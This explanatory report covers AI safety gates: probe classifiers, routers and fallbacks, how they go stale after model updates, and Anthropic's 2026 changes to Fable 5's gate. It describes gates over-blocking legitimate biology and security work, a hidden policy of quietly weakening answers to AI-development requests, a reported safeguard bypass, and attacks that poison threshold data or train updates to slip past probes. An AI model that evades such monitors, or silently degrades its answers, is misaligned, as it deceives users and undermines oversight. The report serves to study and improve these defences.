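A gate should be tested on whole dangerous tasks, because accuracy on single actions can overstate how much harm it prevents. In *OSGuard*, Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan (2026) tested a gate that classified single computer actions with 79.9% accuracy. They then ran an agent on 45 tasks in which an easy shortcut would do damage, such as overwriting unrelated content. The agent completed 28 tasks safely both with and without the gate. Unsafe completions fell from 17 without the gate to 15 with it, a difference that could easily be chance.

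How many legitimate tasks are lost depends on what happens after the gate rejects an action. *RAIL Guard* (2026) reports that checking an agent's actions before they ran had no measurable effect on how many tasks the agent completed. In *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (2026), guards that mainly blocked actions stopped many attacks but often prevented the agent from completing the user's legitimate task. A guard that told the agent what was wrong with its plan preserved more of those tasks while keeping attacks rare. The retries that Claude Code's auto mode allows after a refusal should keep d low for the same reason.

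### Who gets the errors and the delays

A gate that improves average accuracy can also help some groups much more than others. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, found this in models that abstain when their confidence is low. In one of their five datasets, the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, and models tend to rely on words such as "not" as a shortcut. When the model answered only the half of cases it was most confident about, accuracy rose from 65% to 75% on the worst group and from 77% to 95% on the next-worst, so the gap grew from 12 points to 20. On a dataset of celebrity photographs, abstaining more often lowered accuracy on the worst group.

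This happens when a model is confidently wrong about one group. A model trained to detect fluid around the lungs in X-rays may instead learn to detect the chest tube used to treat it. It then does badly on patients with fluid but no tube, who may be the ones nobody has diagnosed. A gate that relies on the model's confidence lets many of these errors through. Jones and colleagues largely solved the problem by training the model to be about equally accurate on every group before it abstains, but a developer with a frozen model can't do that.

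The developer can give each group its own threshold instead. Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, using multiple-choice questions grouped by features such as difficulty. When the mix of groups changed, a single threshold meant to limit errors to 10% exceeded that limit in up to 47% of trials. Separate thresholds reduced this to zero for two of three models on one benchmark, but the share of questions the models answered fell by 22 to 37 percentage points. On a harder benchmark, some models stopped answering altogether.

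Abstaining more often for one group may itself be unfair. Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025), in *Unequal Uncertainty*, consider a lender whose model is less certain about applicants from groups with little data. If the system withholds uncertain predictions, those applicants wait longer and depend more on an individual loan officer's judgment, even when they are as creditworthy as others. Sargeant and colleagues argue this could be unlawful discrimination under the UK's Equality Act 2010. They prefer showing the officer every prediction and flagging the uncertain ones, which they consider easier to defend legally. They don't know whether the flags would improve decisions, since people often follow a model's advice even when it is wrong.

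## What breaks when the model is updated and the gate is not?

Thresholds, recovery rates and savings all apply to one version of a model. Developers eventually replace that version but often leave the gate, a separate component, unchanged. A gate is stale if it has lost accuracy or calibration because its model changed.

*Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), by D. Sculley and colleagues at Google, summarizes the general problem as "changing anything changes everything". A learned component that takes another's output as input also learns to compensate for flaws in that output. Suppose a model's confidence scores run too high and a gate has learned to discount them. If someone corrects the scores, the gate keeps discounting them and the system gets worse. Sculley and colleagues also warned that retraining a model can invalidate a manually set threshold.

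What breaks depends on what the gate relies on. A probe relies on the model's activations, so it can fail if training changes what they represent. For the same reason, the probe in Chen's robot gate would need refitting for a different weak policy. A deferral classifier relies on where the model makes mistakes, so it can fail if the update changes where they occur. A router relies on how strong its models are relative to each other, so if a small model gets much better at coding, an old router will keep sending coding tasks to a large one that costs more.

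Duan (2026) notes in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* that guard models that read text are easier to reuse after an update because they don't read a model's internal states. A guard that reads only the request gives the same score after an update, though the guard may matter more if the new model answers requests that the old one refused. A guard that reads answers could have trouble if the new model writes in an unfamiliar style. Approval classifiers could also have trouble if a new agent uses different commands.

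### A better model can make the system worse

In 2019, Gagan Bansal and colleagues studied updates in teams where a person decides when to follow an AI system's advice. The person does the job of a deferral classifier, having learned from experience where the system tends to be wrong. Bansal and colleagues proposed a compatibility score for updates:

compatibility = (cases that both versions get right) / (cases that the old version gets right).

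A score of 1 means the new version makes no new mistakes. In the experiments, replacing the AI system with a more accurate but less compatible one could make the team perform worse, because people kept trusting it on cases it now got wrong.

The same can happen with a learned gate. In an invented example, a model gets 800 of 1,000 cases right. The gate, an ideal deferral classifier, sends exactly the other 200 to an expert, who gets 180 of them right. Two possible updates each raise the model's accuracy to 85% and leave the gate unchanged.

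| Model | Accuracy alone | Compatibility | Accuracy with the old gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 80% | | 98% |
| Update A: fixes 50 errors, makes no new ones | 85% | 1.0 | 98% |
| Update B: fixes 130 errors, makes 80 new ones | 85% | 0.9 | 90% |

With update B, the gate lets the model decide the same 800 cases as before, but the model now gets 80 of them wrong. The update also fixes 130 errors, which doesn't help because the gate still sends those cases to the expert. Update A leaves the system's accuracy unchanged. If the developer retrained the gate for either update and the expert remained 90% accurate on deferred cases, the system could reach 98.5% accuracy.

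Before switching, a developer can calculate the compatibility score by running both versions on stored cases with known answers. The same records are often enough to retrain a deferral classifier. For example, a hospital that receives a new version of a diagnostic tool could run it on old scans and replace only the old version's scores, because the final diagnoses and the clinicians' readings don't depend on the tool.

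### Do probes still rank requests correctly?

Four studies from 2026 tested what happens to a probe when its model changes. The first, by Duan, appeared in June and covered two openly available chat models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B. Duan trained probes on the original models to detect harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal data, and requests that a model should refuse, then applied them unchanged after twelve kinds of update. Some updates used quantization, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits so that it takes fewer resources to run. The rest used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of additional weights. The results cover 2,520 combinations of model, probe, layer and update.

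| Update | Median change in AUROC | AUROC fell by at least 0.05 | AUROC fell below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization | −0.002 to −0.006 | 1.9% | 0% |
| LoRA | −0.037 | 43% | 14% |
| LoRA on a quantized model | −0.057 | 54% | 14% |

Quantization is meant to preserve a model's behaviour and apparently also preserves most of what probes read, whereas fine-tuning is meant to change behaviour. The damage also varied with what the probe was trained to detect. Probes for personal data lost at least 0.05 AUROC in 57% of tests, compared with 8% for probes that detect requests the model should refuse. When Duan retrained probes on the updated models, they typically recovered 98% of the lost AUROC. The information was still in the activations, but along a different direction from the one the old probe used.

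Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, reached a more optimistic conclusion in October. He trained probes to detect harmful requests on four base models, which have not yet been trained to follow instructions. He then applied the probes to two successors of each model: the developer's chat version and a reasoning model that DeepSeek made by training the base model on about 800,000 examples curated with its R1 model. On the 450 prompts of the XSTest benchmark, the change in AUROC ranged from −0.011 to +0.027.

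This happened even though the updates had changed the activations considerably. The direction that separated harmful from harmless prompts had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees. A linear probe computes the score w·x + b, where x is the list of activations, w is the learned weights and b is a constant. Only changes along w affect the score, so the activations can change a lot while the score stays the same. Under a simple model in which rotation was the only change, a probe would keep a share of the separation equal to the cosine of the angle, or 82% at 35 degrees. The probes kept 88% to 98% on the reasoning models.

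The studies disagree, and their different methods only partly explain why. Tsatsos used the layer that best separated the two kinds of prompt, whereas Duan's figures cover six fixed layers, including some that probably suit the task poorly. Nearly half of the large drops Duan found came from probes for personal data, which Tsatsos didn't test. But the choice of task can't fully explain the disagreement. Duan's refusal probes used XSTest and lost a median of only 0.005. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, Bakker and Louizos (2026) also trained probes on XSTest, then fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models on a few hundred examples of refusals. Ordinary probes lost an average of 0.05 to 0.10, including on the 7-billion-parameter model Duan used.

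### The threshold can fail while the ranking survives

AUROC measures only how a gate ranks cases. Suppose the scores of harmless and harmful requests follow bell curves with means of 0 and 3, each with a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of 2.33 stops 1% of the harmless requests and 75% of the harmful ones. The table shows what happens if an update changes every score in the same way and the developer keeps the threshold.

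| Change to every score | Harmless requests stopped | Harmful requests caught | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 75% | 0.98 |
| Rises by 1 | 9% | 95% | 0.98 |
| Falls by 1 | 0.04% | 37% | 0.98 |
| Multiplied by 1.5 | 6% | 93% | 0.98 |

None of these changes affects the order of the scores, so the AUROC stays the same. A threshold set by a conformal method would fail in the same way.

Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, found this failure in real models. They trained probes to detect harmful prompts, set each threshold to stop 1% of harmless ones, and kept the probes and thresholds unchanged when they moved to a newer model. Their November study covers 16 updates among publicly available models of up to 9 billion parameters, two of which were tested on a second dataset, for 18 tests in all. The false-positive rate at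 least doubled in ten tests and fell by more than half in one. No AUROC changed by more than 0.006, and none of the 18 probes was stale by Duan's criteria.

The table gives some of the results. The second column is an average over many random choices of the prompts used to set the threshold.

| Update | False-positive rate multiplied by | Harmful prompts caught | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B v0.1 to its chat version | 17.4 | 40% → 79% | 0.917 → 0.911 |
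| Gemma-2-9B to its chat version | 6.8 | 41% → 68% | 0.920 → 0.921 |
| Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B | 3.2 | 42% → 57% | 0.916 → 0.916 |
| Qwen2-7B chat to Qwen2.5-7B chat | 1.0 | 74% → 70% | 0.979 → 0.975 |
| Mistral-7B chat v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.06 | 74% → 37% | 0.978 → 0.973 |

In the first row, the share of harmless prompts that the probe stopped rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, and users would complain within hours. The failure in the last row is probably more dangerous, because the probe went from catching three quarters of harmful prompts to catching about a third, and the only visible sign would be fewer false alarms.

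Nine of the ten large increases came from updates that started with a base model. The eight updates between models already trained to follow instructions caused the other large increase and the only large decrease. This suggests that a company moving between two versions of a chat product faces less risk, but Shire and Kim caution that they couldn't separate the effect of the kind of update from that of prompt formatting. In two of the ten increases, including the only one between chat models, the formatting changed along with the weights.

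The content of the training matters as well. Shire and Kim fine-tuned Mistral-7B on either general instructions or safety data. After 25 steps, the false-positive rate was typically off by a factor of about 1.6 with general training and about 10 with safety training. They suggest that safety training moves harmless prompts towards the side that the probe classifies as harmful. After 100 steps of safety training, the factor was smaller, at about 4.6. Each figure comes from a single training run, but the results are a reason not to assume that the gate still works as well after a safety update.

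Tsatsos's results show the same problem. On the base models, his probes blocked 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sound harmful when the threshold was left at its default. On the DeepSeek successors, they blocked 38% to 68%. His claim that probes are reusable is compatible with Shire and Kim's finding that they fail, because after these updates the old probe still ranked requests about as well as before, but its error rates at a fixed threshold could change drastically. A developer can be fairly optimistic about reusing a probe to compare prompts, but has to check the threshold when using it to block them.

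### Finding and repairing a stale probe

The simplest check runs stored harmless prompts through the updated model and counts how many the probe now stops. It needs no new labels. Shire and Kim compared this check with two others on 156 combinations of update and layer. The second estimates the false-positive rate from the mean and standard deviation of the scores, and the third applies Duan's limits on AUROC.

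| Check | Damaged thresholds detected | Undamaged thresholds cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Count the stored prompts stopped | 94% | 89% |
| Estimate from mean and standard deviation | 92% | 90% |
| Look for a large fall in AUROC | 2% | 100% |

A threshold counts as damaged here if its false-positive rate at least doubled or halved. The second check works because most of the changes were close to those in the invented example, where the scores moved up or down and spread out or bunched together but kept roughly the same shape. For nine of the updates, this description predicted the new false-positive rate to within a factor of 1.5 in 57 of 63 cases.

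A company with many probes may not want to check them all after each update. Duan trained a predictor on facts available beforehand, such as the kind of update, the layer, and how clearly the probe had separated the original examples. If a team could recheck only 30% of its probes, using this predictor to choose them would find up to 38 percentage points more of the large AUROC drops than simpler methods would. But because it predicts changes in AUROC, it might miss many thresholds like those Shire and Kim found.

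#### Re-setting the threshold

If the update has preserved the ranking, the developer only has to choose a new threshold. Shire and Kim ran 1,000 stored harmless prompts through each updated model and set the threshold so that the probe stopped 1% of them. In the nine tests where they tried this, the false-positive rate on other harmless prompts returned to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target.

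Setting a new threshold doesn't guarantee the old detection rate. After the Mistral update in the first row of the table, the probe caught 35% of harmful prompts with the new threshold, compared with 40% before the update. The stored prompts must also resemble those that users send, and nobody else should be able to alter them. A threshold that stops 1% of 1,000 stored prompts sits at about the tenth-highest score. If an attacker adds ten harmful prompts that score higher than every harmless one, the threshold will fall among their scores. In Shire and Kim's tests, the probe then caught less than 2% of harmful prompts.

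An attacker who controls the update can do subtler damage. Shire and Kim trained updates to lower the scores of one category of harmful prompts and leave the others alone. For one of three categories, three of five attempts cut detection by at least 10 percentage points without triggering either the AUROC check or the estimate from the mean and standard deviation. A small set of labelled harmful prompts from each category, unknown to the attacker, revealed all three attempts. Checking only harmless prompts is therefore not enough if the developer doesn't fully trust the new model's source.

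#### Realigning the activations

If the ranking has got worse too, the developer can try to translate the new activations back into the old ones. Duan ran the same unlabelled prompts through the old and new models and fitted a matrix A that turned each new list of activations, x, into approximately the old one. The unchanged probe then reads Ax instead of x. In one set of tests, this repaired all 111 damaged probes. The criterion was lenient, because a probe counted as repaired if it regained half of its lost AUROC or rose above 0.70, but recovery was nearly complete. Probes for personal data, for example, returned to between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the updates.

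Shire and Kim found that realignment does not reliably fix the threshold. They fitted the matrix in two ways. With one, the false-positive rate was still off target by more than a factor of 1.5 in every test. With the other, which allowed only rotations and reflections, it was that far off in roughly half of the tests. Duan recommends realignment as the default repair, but these results suggest that the developer also needs to set a new threshold after realigning.

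#### Anchoring

Bakker and Louizos tried to make probes less dependent on one version of a model in the first place. Their probe doesn't read the activations directly. It reads how similar they are to the activations for a fixed list of example prompts, called anchors. For activations x and an anchor's activations a, the measure is the angle

arccos(x·a / (|x||a|)).

With 300 anchors, the probe receives 300 numbers, whatever the size of the model. In the main version, Bakker and Louizos join the activations from many layers into one list before measuring the angles. The table shows how much AUROC the probes lost after the model was fine-tuned on refusals, as a range over four training set-ups.

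| Model | Ordinary probe | Anchored, single layers | Anchored, six layers joined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.080 to 0.098 | 0.040 to 0.074 | 0.033 to 0.042 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.048 to 0.081 | 0.065 to 0.130 | 0.001 to 0.012 |

Anchoring with joined layers clearly helped, but the reason is uncertain. On the larger model, anchored probes that read a single layer did worse than ordinary ones, so much of the benefit may come from joining the layers. Running the anchors through the updated model as well made little difference to the joined version in some tests and made the loss worse in others. It should have helped if anchoring works because an update moves the anchors and the requests together, preserving the angles between them.

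The method can also carry a probe to an unrelated model. Probes that detect harmful answers to prompts from the BeaverTails dataset averaged an AUROC of 0.86 on models they were not trained on, compared with 0.95 for probes trained on those models. An ordinary probe moved between two models of the same width and depth did no better than chance on trivia questions. But how well the method works depends on the model and the task. On OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, a transferred probe that predicts whether a maths solution will be right had an AUROC of 0.52, while one trained on that model reached 0.79. These figures don't measure whether an old threshold would still work, so anchored probes need the same check as ordinary ones.

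#### Retraining

Since retrained probes recover nearly everything, a developer with labelled data may find it simplest to train a new probe. If the labels mark which requests are harmful, the developer can reuse them and run the old requests through the new model, because a request's harmfulness doesn't depend on which model receives it. But if the probe predicts whether the model's own answer will be wrong or harmful, someone has to label the new model's answers. Anchoring and realignment are most useful in this second case, or when the developer never had the labels.

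### Routers facing new models

Most routers learn something specific about each model in their pool, such as a separate set of weights, and can't assess a model that joins later. Jitkrittum, Narasimhan and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Model Routing for Efficient LLM Inference*, describe a router that can. It sorts a large collection of unlabelled prompts into clusters. When a new model arrives, the developer runs it on a small set of prompts with known answers and records its error rate in each cluster. For each request, the router finds the nearest cluster and picks the model with the lowest value of

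error rate in the cluster + λ × price,

where λ again sets the importance of price. If a new model gets 10% of coding prompts wrong and an existing one at the same price gets 20% wrong, coding requests go to the new model from then on. Nobody has to retrain the router.

The method assumes that a model's average error in a cluster is close to its error on each request in that cluster. Jitkrittum and colleagues prove that the router's expected loss exceeds an ideal router's by no more than the expected worst-case gap between these two errors. In tests on four benchmarks, which included more than 30 models that the router had not seen during training, it balanced accuracy and cost better than the main alternatives. *R2-Router* (2026) extends the method by also predicting how a model's quality depends on the length of its answer. When its pool grew from 6 models to 11, it scored 0.623 on a combined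 measure of quality and cost, compared with 0.590 for the original method.

Other routers can use new models but perform measurably worse than routers fully trained on them. *RLCascadeRouter* (2026) reads a short written description of each model. When the three models it used most, including GPT-5, were replaced and the router was left unchanged, its average score fell from 59.3% to 54.0%. A router trained on the new pool scored about 60.6%, so the new models were slightly better as a group and the whole loss came from not retraining. The old router used the replacements for 98% of questions, as often as the retrained one did, so it must have picked the wrong ones or used them in the wrong order. *PersonalizedRouter* (2025) learned from ten models and then received a few examples of five new ones. In one test, it reached 86% of the performance of its fully trained version.

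In *Pretrain Once, Route Anywhere*, Lai and Ye (2026) trained a router to handle new models from the start. Its training data contained 1.73 million records of how well models had answered queries, with the models' names removed. The router therefore had to evaluate each model from a sample of its past results, and it can do the same for a model released later. Lai and Ye tested it on questions with images, a type of task absent from its training data. The table compares it with the cluster method and a simple baseline that seems to pick whichever model has the best average on the sample.

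| Sample of results per model | Lai and Ye | Jitkrittum and colleagues | Best average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 queries | 73.2 | 69.9 | 70.7 |
| 64 queries | 75.0 | 74.3 | 74.4 |
| 40% of each dataset | 76.1 | 76.1 | 75.8 |

With eight queries per model, the cluster method did worse than the baseline, probably because that is too few to estimate an error rate for each cluster. With plenty of results, the two routers performed almost equally, and neither was much better than the baseline. Lai and Ye's router is therefore most useful in the first days after a model's release, when few results exist. In a separate test that added one new model to the pool, 16 results were enough for the router to do better with the new model than without it.

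## What changes when the gate or the fallback is updated and the model is not?

A developer can also update the gate or the fallback model and leave the main model alone. The main model's abilities stay the same, but users get different answers, and requests that the old gate stopped may get through. In one unusually well documented case, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, and changed its gate at least three times in the next two months.

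### One model behind two gates

Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 have identical weights. Anthropic released Mythos 5 to a few vetted organisations that defend critical software, and released Fable 5 to the public with additional classifiers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models lists the subjects that trigger these classifiers: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, attempts to copy the model's abilities (distillation), and work that could speed up the development of frontier AI.

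Anthropic's own apps sent a flagged request to the most recent Opus model, which was Claude Opus 4.8 at launch, and showed the user a notice. Developers who used Fable 5 in their own software got a refusal with a stated reason, unless they had set up a fallback. The same false alarm could therefore do more harm in another company's product than in Anthropic's.

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weights, so any difference between them comes from the gate and the fallback. In cybersecurity tests, Fable 5 performed about as well as Opus 4.8 because the gate kept routing the work to Opus 4.8. A new gate or fallback could change those results without retraining the main model.

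Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, says that the safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions on average, so over 95% had no fallback. Some users may be interrupted far more often than this average. Suppose 3% of sessions concern biology and the gate interrupts all of them, along with 1% of other sessions (invented figures). About 96% of all sessions would have no fallback, but a biologist could hardly use the model at work. Anthropic later said that it had launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. Security researchers also complained about blocked requests. SC Media quotes Valentina Palmiotti of IBM, who wrote that the model rejected even "innocuous tasks like reading a blog post".

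Many of these false alarms resulted from Anthropic's deliberate choice to give Fable 5 a wider safety margin than earlier models. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories, two of which are "dual use", meaning useful for both attack and defence.

| Category | Examples | What Fable 5's gate was meant to do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block everything |
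| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, developing exploits | Block, until Anthropic can verify who is asking |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction |
| Benign | Debugging, fixing known flaws, security training | Allow, with some false alarms |

The safety margin is mostly in the third row. Lowering the threshold widens it and also gives some protection against jailbreaks. Suppose a dangerous request scores 0.9 and a jailbreak lowers its score to 0.5. A gate with a threshold of 0.6 would let it through, but one with a threshold of 0.3 would still stop it. With the lower threshold, a weak jailbreak may succeed only with requests that were probably harmless anyway.

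### Three updates to Fable 5's gate

The table lists the main changes up to September. Anthropic's announcements of the first three updates mention no change to the main model.

| Date in 2026 | Main model | Change to the gate | Fallback | Published result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 9 | Fable 5 | Launch | Opus 4.8, but hidden limits for AI development | Under 5% of sessions affected |
| June 11 | Fable 5 | Limits on AI development become visible | Opus 4.8 | None |
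| July 1 | Fable 5 | Retrained cybersecurity classifier | Opus 4.8 | Over 99% of attempts with one technique blocked |
| August 7 | Fable 5 | New biology rules, retrained classifier | Opus 5 for biology | About 85% fewer biology fallbacks |
| September 1 | Fable 5.1 | New cybersecurity rules, updated classifier | Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity, Opus 5 for biology | About 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions for some users |

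#### Hidden limits

At launch, if a request was about developing frontier language models, the system could make the answer less effective without telling the user. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, describes a "huge outcry" over this. Within two days, Anthropic apologised and announced that flagged requests would visibly go to Opus 4.8 instead.

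Anthropic said that people can probe a visible gate, so it has to be robust, which takes time. A hidden gate can cover a narrower set of requests and raise few false alarms. This argument has some force, because an attacker who sees each block learns which wordings fail. But because the gate was hidden, researchers who got a weakened answer by mistake would have had no reason to report it, and might have drawn false conclusions from it. A low number of complaints would therefore be poor evidence that the gate was accurate.

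#### The reported bypass

On June 12, the US government imposed export controls on both models. It had learned of a report in which Amazon researchers bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got help with security work that the gate should have stopped. The order barred foreign nationals from using the models. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone.

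Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that the administration feared hostile actors could get around the safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* objected that the bypass was narrow and that withdrawing models on such grounds would halt nearly all new releases in the industry. Anthropic later tested several weaker models, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, and all of them could reproduce the most serious result in the report, a demonstration of how to exploit one flaw. This is evidence that the failure did little harm, but the gate still let through something it was meant to stop.

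The dispute also shows that a company's ability to offer a model may depend on its gate. The reported weakness was in Fable 5's safeguards, but the order cut off everyone's access to the underlying model, including that of the vetted users of Mythos 5. The government let some US organisations return to Mythos 5 on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30.

Fable 5 came back on July 1 with a retrained cybersecurity classifier. Anthropic reported that the new classifier blocked the technique from the report in over 99% of cases, but also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. The company did not say how many more. The 99% figure applies only to a technique that the developers knew about and had trained the classifier to recognise, so it doesn't show that the classifier misses under 1% of attacks in general. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the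 US Department of Commerce, tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, judged both extremely strong.

Soon afterwards, Anthropic published a draft scale for rating how serious a bypass is. The rating depends on how much the bypass adds to the tools attackers already have, how many tasks it works on, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily others could discover it. A bypass that adds nothing rates zero. One that revealed the Log4Shell flaw in December 2021 would have been serious, assuming no other tool could find the flaw then, but it would rate zero today because every scanner detects the flaw. A gate's miss can therefore become less serious over time even if neither the gate nor the model changes.

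Based on Anthropic's account, the June bypass would probably rate at or near zero on the scale. Anthropic has an obvious interest in a scale that gives that result, but a developer still needs some way to rank bypasses, because every patch can add false alarms, as the July one did.

#### The biology update

Anthropic intended the August update to reduce false alarms. The new biology rules described permitted uses in detail, and the company asked internal and external experts to comment on them. With the retrained classifier, Fable 5 could answer more questions about symptoms and lab results, and give clinicians more help. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to another model.

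Biology fallbacks fell by 85%, but that figure doesn't measure how many harmful requests the gate now missed. In this invented example, two new gates both reduce fallbacks by 85%.

| Requests stopped | Old gate | New gate A | New gate B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 980 | 130 | 140 |
| Harmful | 20 | 20 | 10 |
| Total | 1,000 | 150 | 150 |

Gate A catches every harmful request that the old gate caught, while gate B misses half of them. Anthropic says it verified that the new classifier "would still generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use research. The body of the announcement gives no miss rate for either version, so an outsider can't tell how close the real update came to gate A. The July announcement also doesn't give overall miss rates from before and after its update.

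Publishing a detailed breakdown of the gate's misses could guide attackers to the weakest category. But a single overall miss rate for each version would reveal much less, and would let users and governments judge what the company had given up to reduce interruptions.

### When the main model changes too

On September 1, Anthropic replaced Fable 5 with Fable 5.1. The main model, the cybersecurity classifier and the rules changed together, so the effect of the new classifier is hard to isolate.

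News reports differ on what fell by 60%. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* describes roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session for some users. ITPro's *Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.1 ‘sets a new standard for coding’* calls it a 60% reduction in false positives. The two measures would fall equally only if correct interventions fell by the same proportion. Axios also lists 85% fewer interventions for biology, but this is probably the August figure repeated, not a further cut.

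Part of the fall in interventions must come from the new rules. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 explains that all users may now ask the model to look for vulnerabilities in source code. The gate still blocks the same search in compiled programs, which attackers do more often because they may not have the source code. If the old gate stopped 100 searches of source code and the new one allows them, interventions fall by 100 even if the classifier is no better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

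The new model may also have affected the gate, because the gate's first stage is a probe and a model update can change a probe's error rates, as the previous section explained. But the July and August updates apparently did not change the main model, so its activations for a given request should have stayed the same.

Anthropic published a measure of misses in September. It compares several models, each with its own safeguards, by the share of harmful cybersecurity examples that the safeguards flagged. Fable 5.1 reached the top of the scale. This is useful evidence that reducing false alarms didn't make the safeguards miss many more harmful examples. But the measure compares products, not successive versions of Fable 5's gate, so it doesn't show what the July patch did. It also can't distinguish a gate that scores almost perfectly from a better one.

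Fable 5.2 followed on November 9. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) confirms that the two again share one underlying model. Mythos 5.2 scored 76.3% on a cybersecurity test called CyScenarioBench, up from 61.7% for Mythos 5.1. If the gate misses the same share of harmful requests as before, each miss may now do more damage. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, most of the company's apps still send flagged cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8 and flagged biology requests to Opus 5.

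### What a new fallback changes

The fallback determines how much a false alarm costs and how much danger remains after a correct one. Suppose an answer to a harmless request is worth V if it comes from the main model and v if it comes from the fallback. An answer to a harmful request does harm H if it comes from the main model and h if it comes from the fallback. If the request is harmful with probability q, switching models loses (1 − q)(V − v) on average and prevents harm of q(H − h). The gate should therefore switch when q is greater than

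(V − v) / [(V − v) + (H − h)].

The table applies this with invented values of V = 10 and H = 1,000.

| Fallback | v | h | Loss from a false alarm | Harm prevented by a correct alarm | Switch when q exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0 | 0 | 10 | 1,000 | 0.99% |
| Older model | 6 | 100 | 4 | 900 | 0.44% |
| Newer model, slightly more dangerous | 8 | 200 | 2 | 800 | 0.25% |
| Newer model, much more dangerous | 8 | 700 | 2 | 300 | 0.66% |

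A useful fallback justifies a more cautious gate, because a false alarm does less damage. This helps explain why Anthropic could give Fable 5 such a wide safety margin. If the fallback is nearly as dangerous as the main model, however, even a correct alarm prevents little of the harm. In the last row, 70% of it remains. The best threshold differs in every row, although the main model and the accuracy of the gate's scores stay the same.

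Anthropic replaced Opus 4.8 with Opus 5 as the fallback for biology. It describes Opus 5 as better at biology than Opus 4.8, but less capable than Fable 5 at long research tasks that could pose a significant risk. A student whose question triggers a false alarm should now get a better answer, but someone with harmful intentions may also get slightly more help. Neither effect depends on the gate, so a count of fallbacks would not show either.

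Cybersecurity requests still went to Opus 4.8, probably because Opus 5 has its own cybersecurity gate that falls back to Opus 4.8. Sending flagged requests to Opus 5 first would often just add a step.

Anthropic also could not safely keep its launch rule of using the most recent Opus model as the fallback for every subject. Without safeguards, Opus 5.5 scored 67.6% on CyScenarioBench and 82.6% on a test of protein design, compared with 61.7% and 79.1% for Mythos 5.1, the model behind Fable 5.1's gate. An unguarded Opus 5.5 would therefore have been a more capable fallback in these subjects than the model the gate had blocked. Opus 5.5 has its own gates, but the safety of Fable's fallback would then depend on them. A developer therefore has to review the fallback for each subject whenever a new model becomes available.

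A false alarm early in a long task can also weaken many of the answers that follow. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that the conversation stays on the Opus model until the user switches back. Even then, the gate may fire again if the original request is still part of the conversation, because the gate processes the same input as the model.

Anthropic also charges for requests blocked before any output if the classifier for biology, distillation or AI development fired, but not if the cybersecurity classifier did. The charge is meant to disrupt coordinated attacks. Anthropic says it charges for those three categories because they had the lowest false-positive rates as of September 2026. Fable's cybersecurity gate was evidently still the one most likely to block ordinary users by mistake.

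### Testing a new gate before release

#### Replaying requests

Giving two gates the same stored requests is the most direct way to compare them. Before releasing Fable 5.1, Anthropic sampled cybersecurity traffic from Opus 4.7 and 4.8 and had a language model pick out the purely defensive sessions. Fable 5.1 blocked significantly fewer of these than Fable 5, but more than Opus 5. Anthropic also replayed requests that asked a model to find vulnerabilities, separating those that involved source code from those that involved compiled programs. This second test could reveal misses as well as false alarms, and it showed that Claude Sonnet 5's gate did not catch all the requests involving compiled programs.

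Because a replay reuses the same requests, a change in the mix of users can't explain the results. But Anthropic drew the vulnerability requests from traffic that its monitoring probes had picked out, so the sample would miss any kind of request that the probes overlook. The language model that sorts the requests can also make mistakes, and stored conversations can't show how people would respond to the new gate, for example by rewording a blocked request or giving up.

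#### Running the new gate in the background

A shadow deployment, like the month-long one by Cunningham and colleagues, solves the problem of old data. It suits an update particularly well, because the old gate stays in force while the developer records both gates' decisions on every live request. It doesn't show how attackers would adapt to the new gate, since that gate isn't blocking anything yet.

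#### Comparing decisions case by case

A developer who has the decisions of both the old gate and the updated one can estimate how the update changes the number of misses without finding every miss. In this invented example, the two gates score the same 100,000 requests.

| | Old gate stops | Old gate allows |
|---|---|---|
| New gate stops | 350 | 50 |
| New gate allows | 650 | 98,950 |

Reviewers need to read only the 700 requests on which the gates disagree. Suppose 5 of the 650 newly allowed requests and 20 of the 50 newly stopped ones are harmful. The new gate then catches 15 more harmful requests and stops 615 fewer harmless ones. Reviewers can skip the 98,950 requests that both gates allowed, because any harmful ones among them don't change the difference between the gates.

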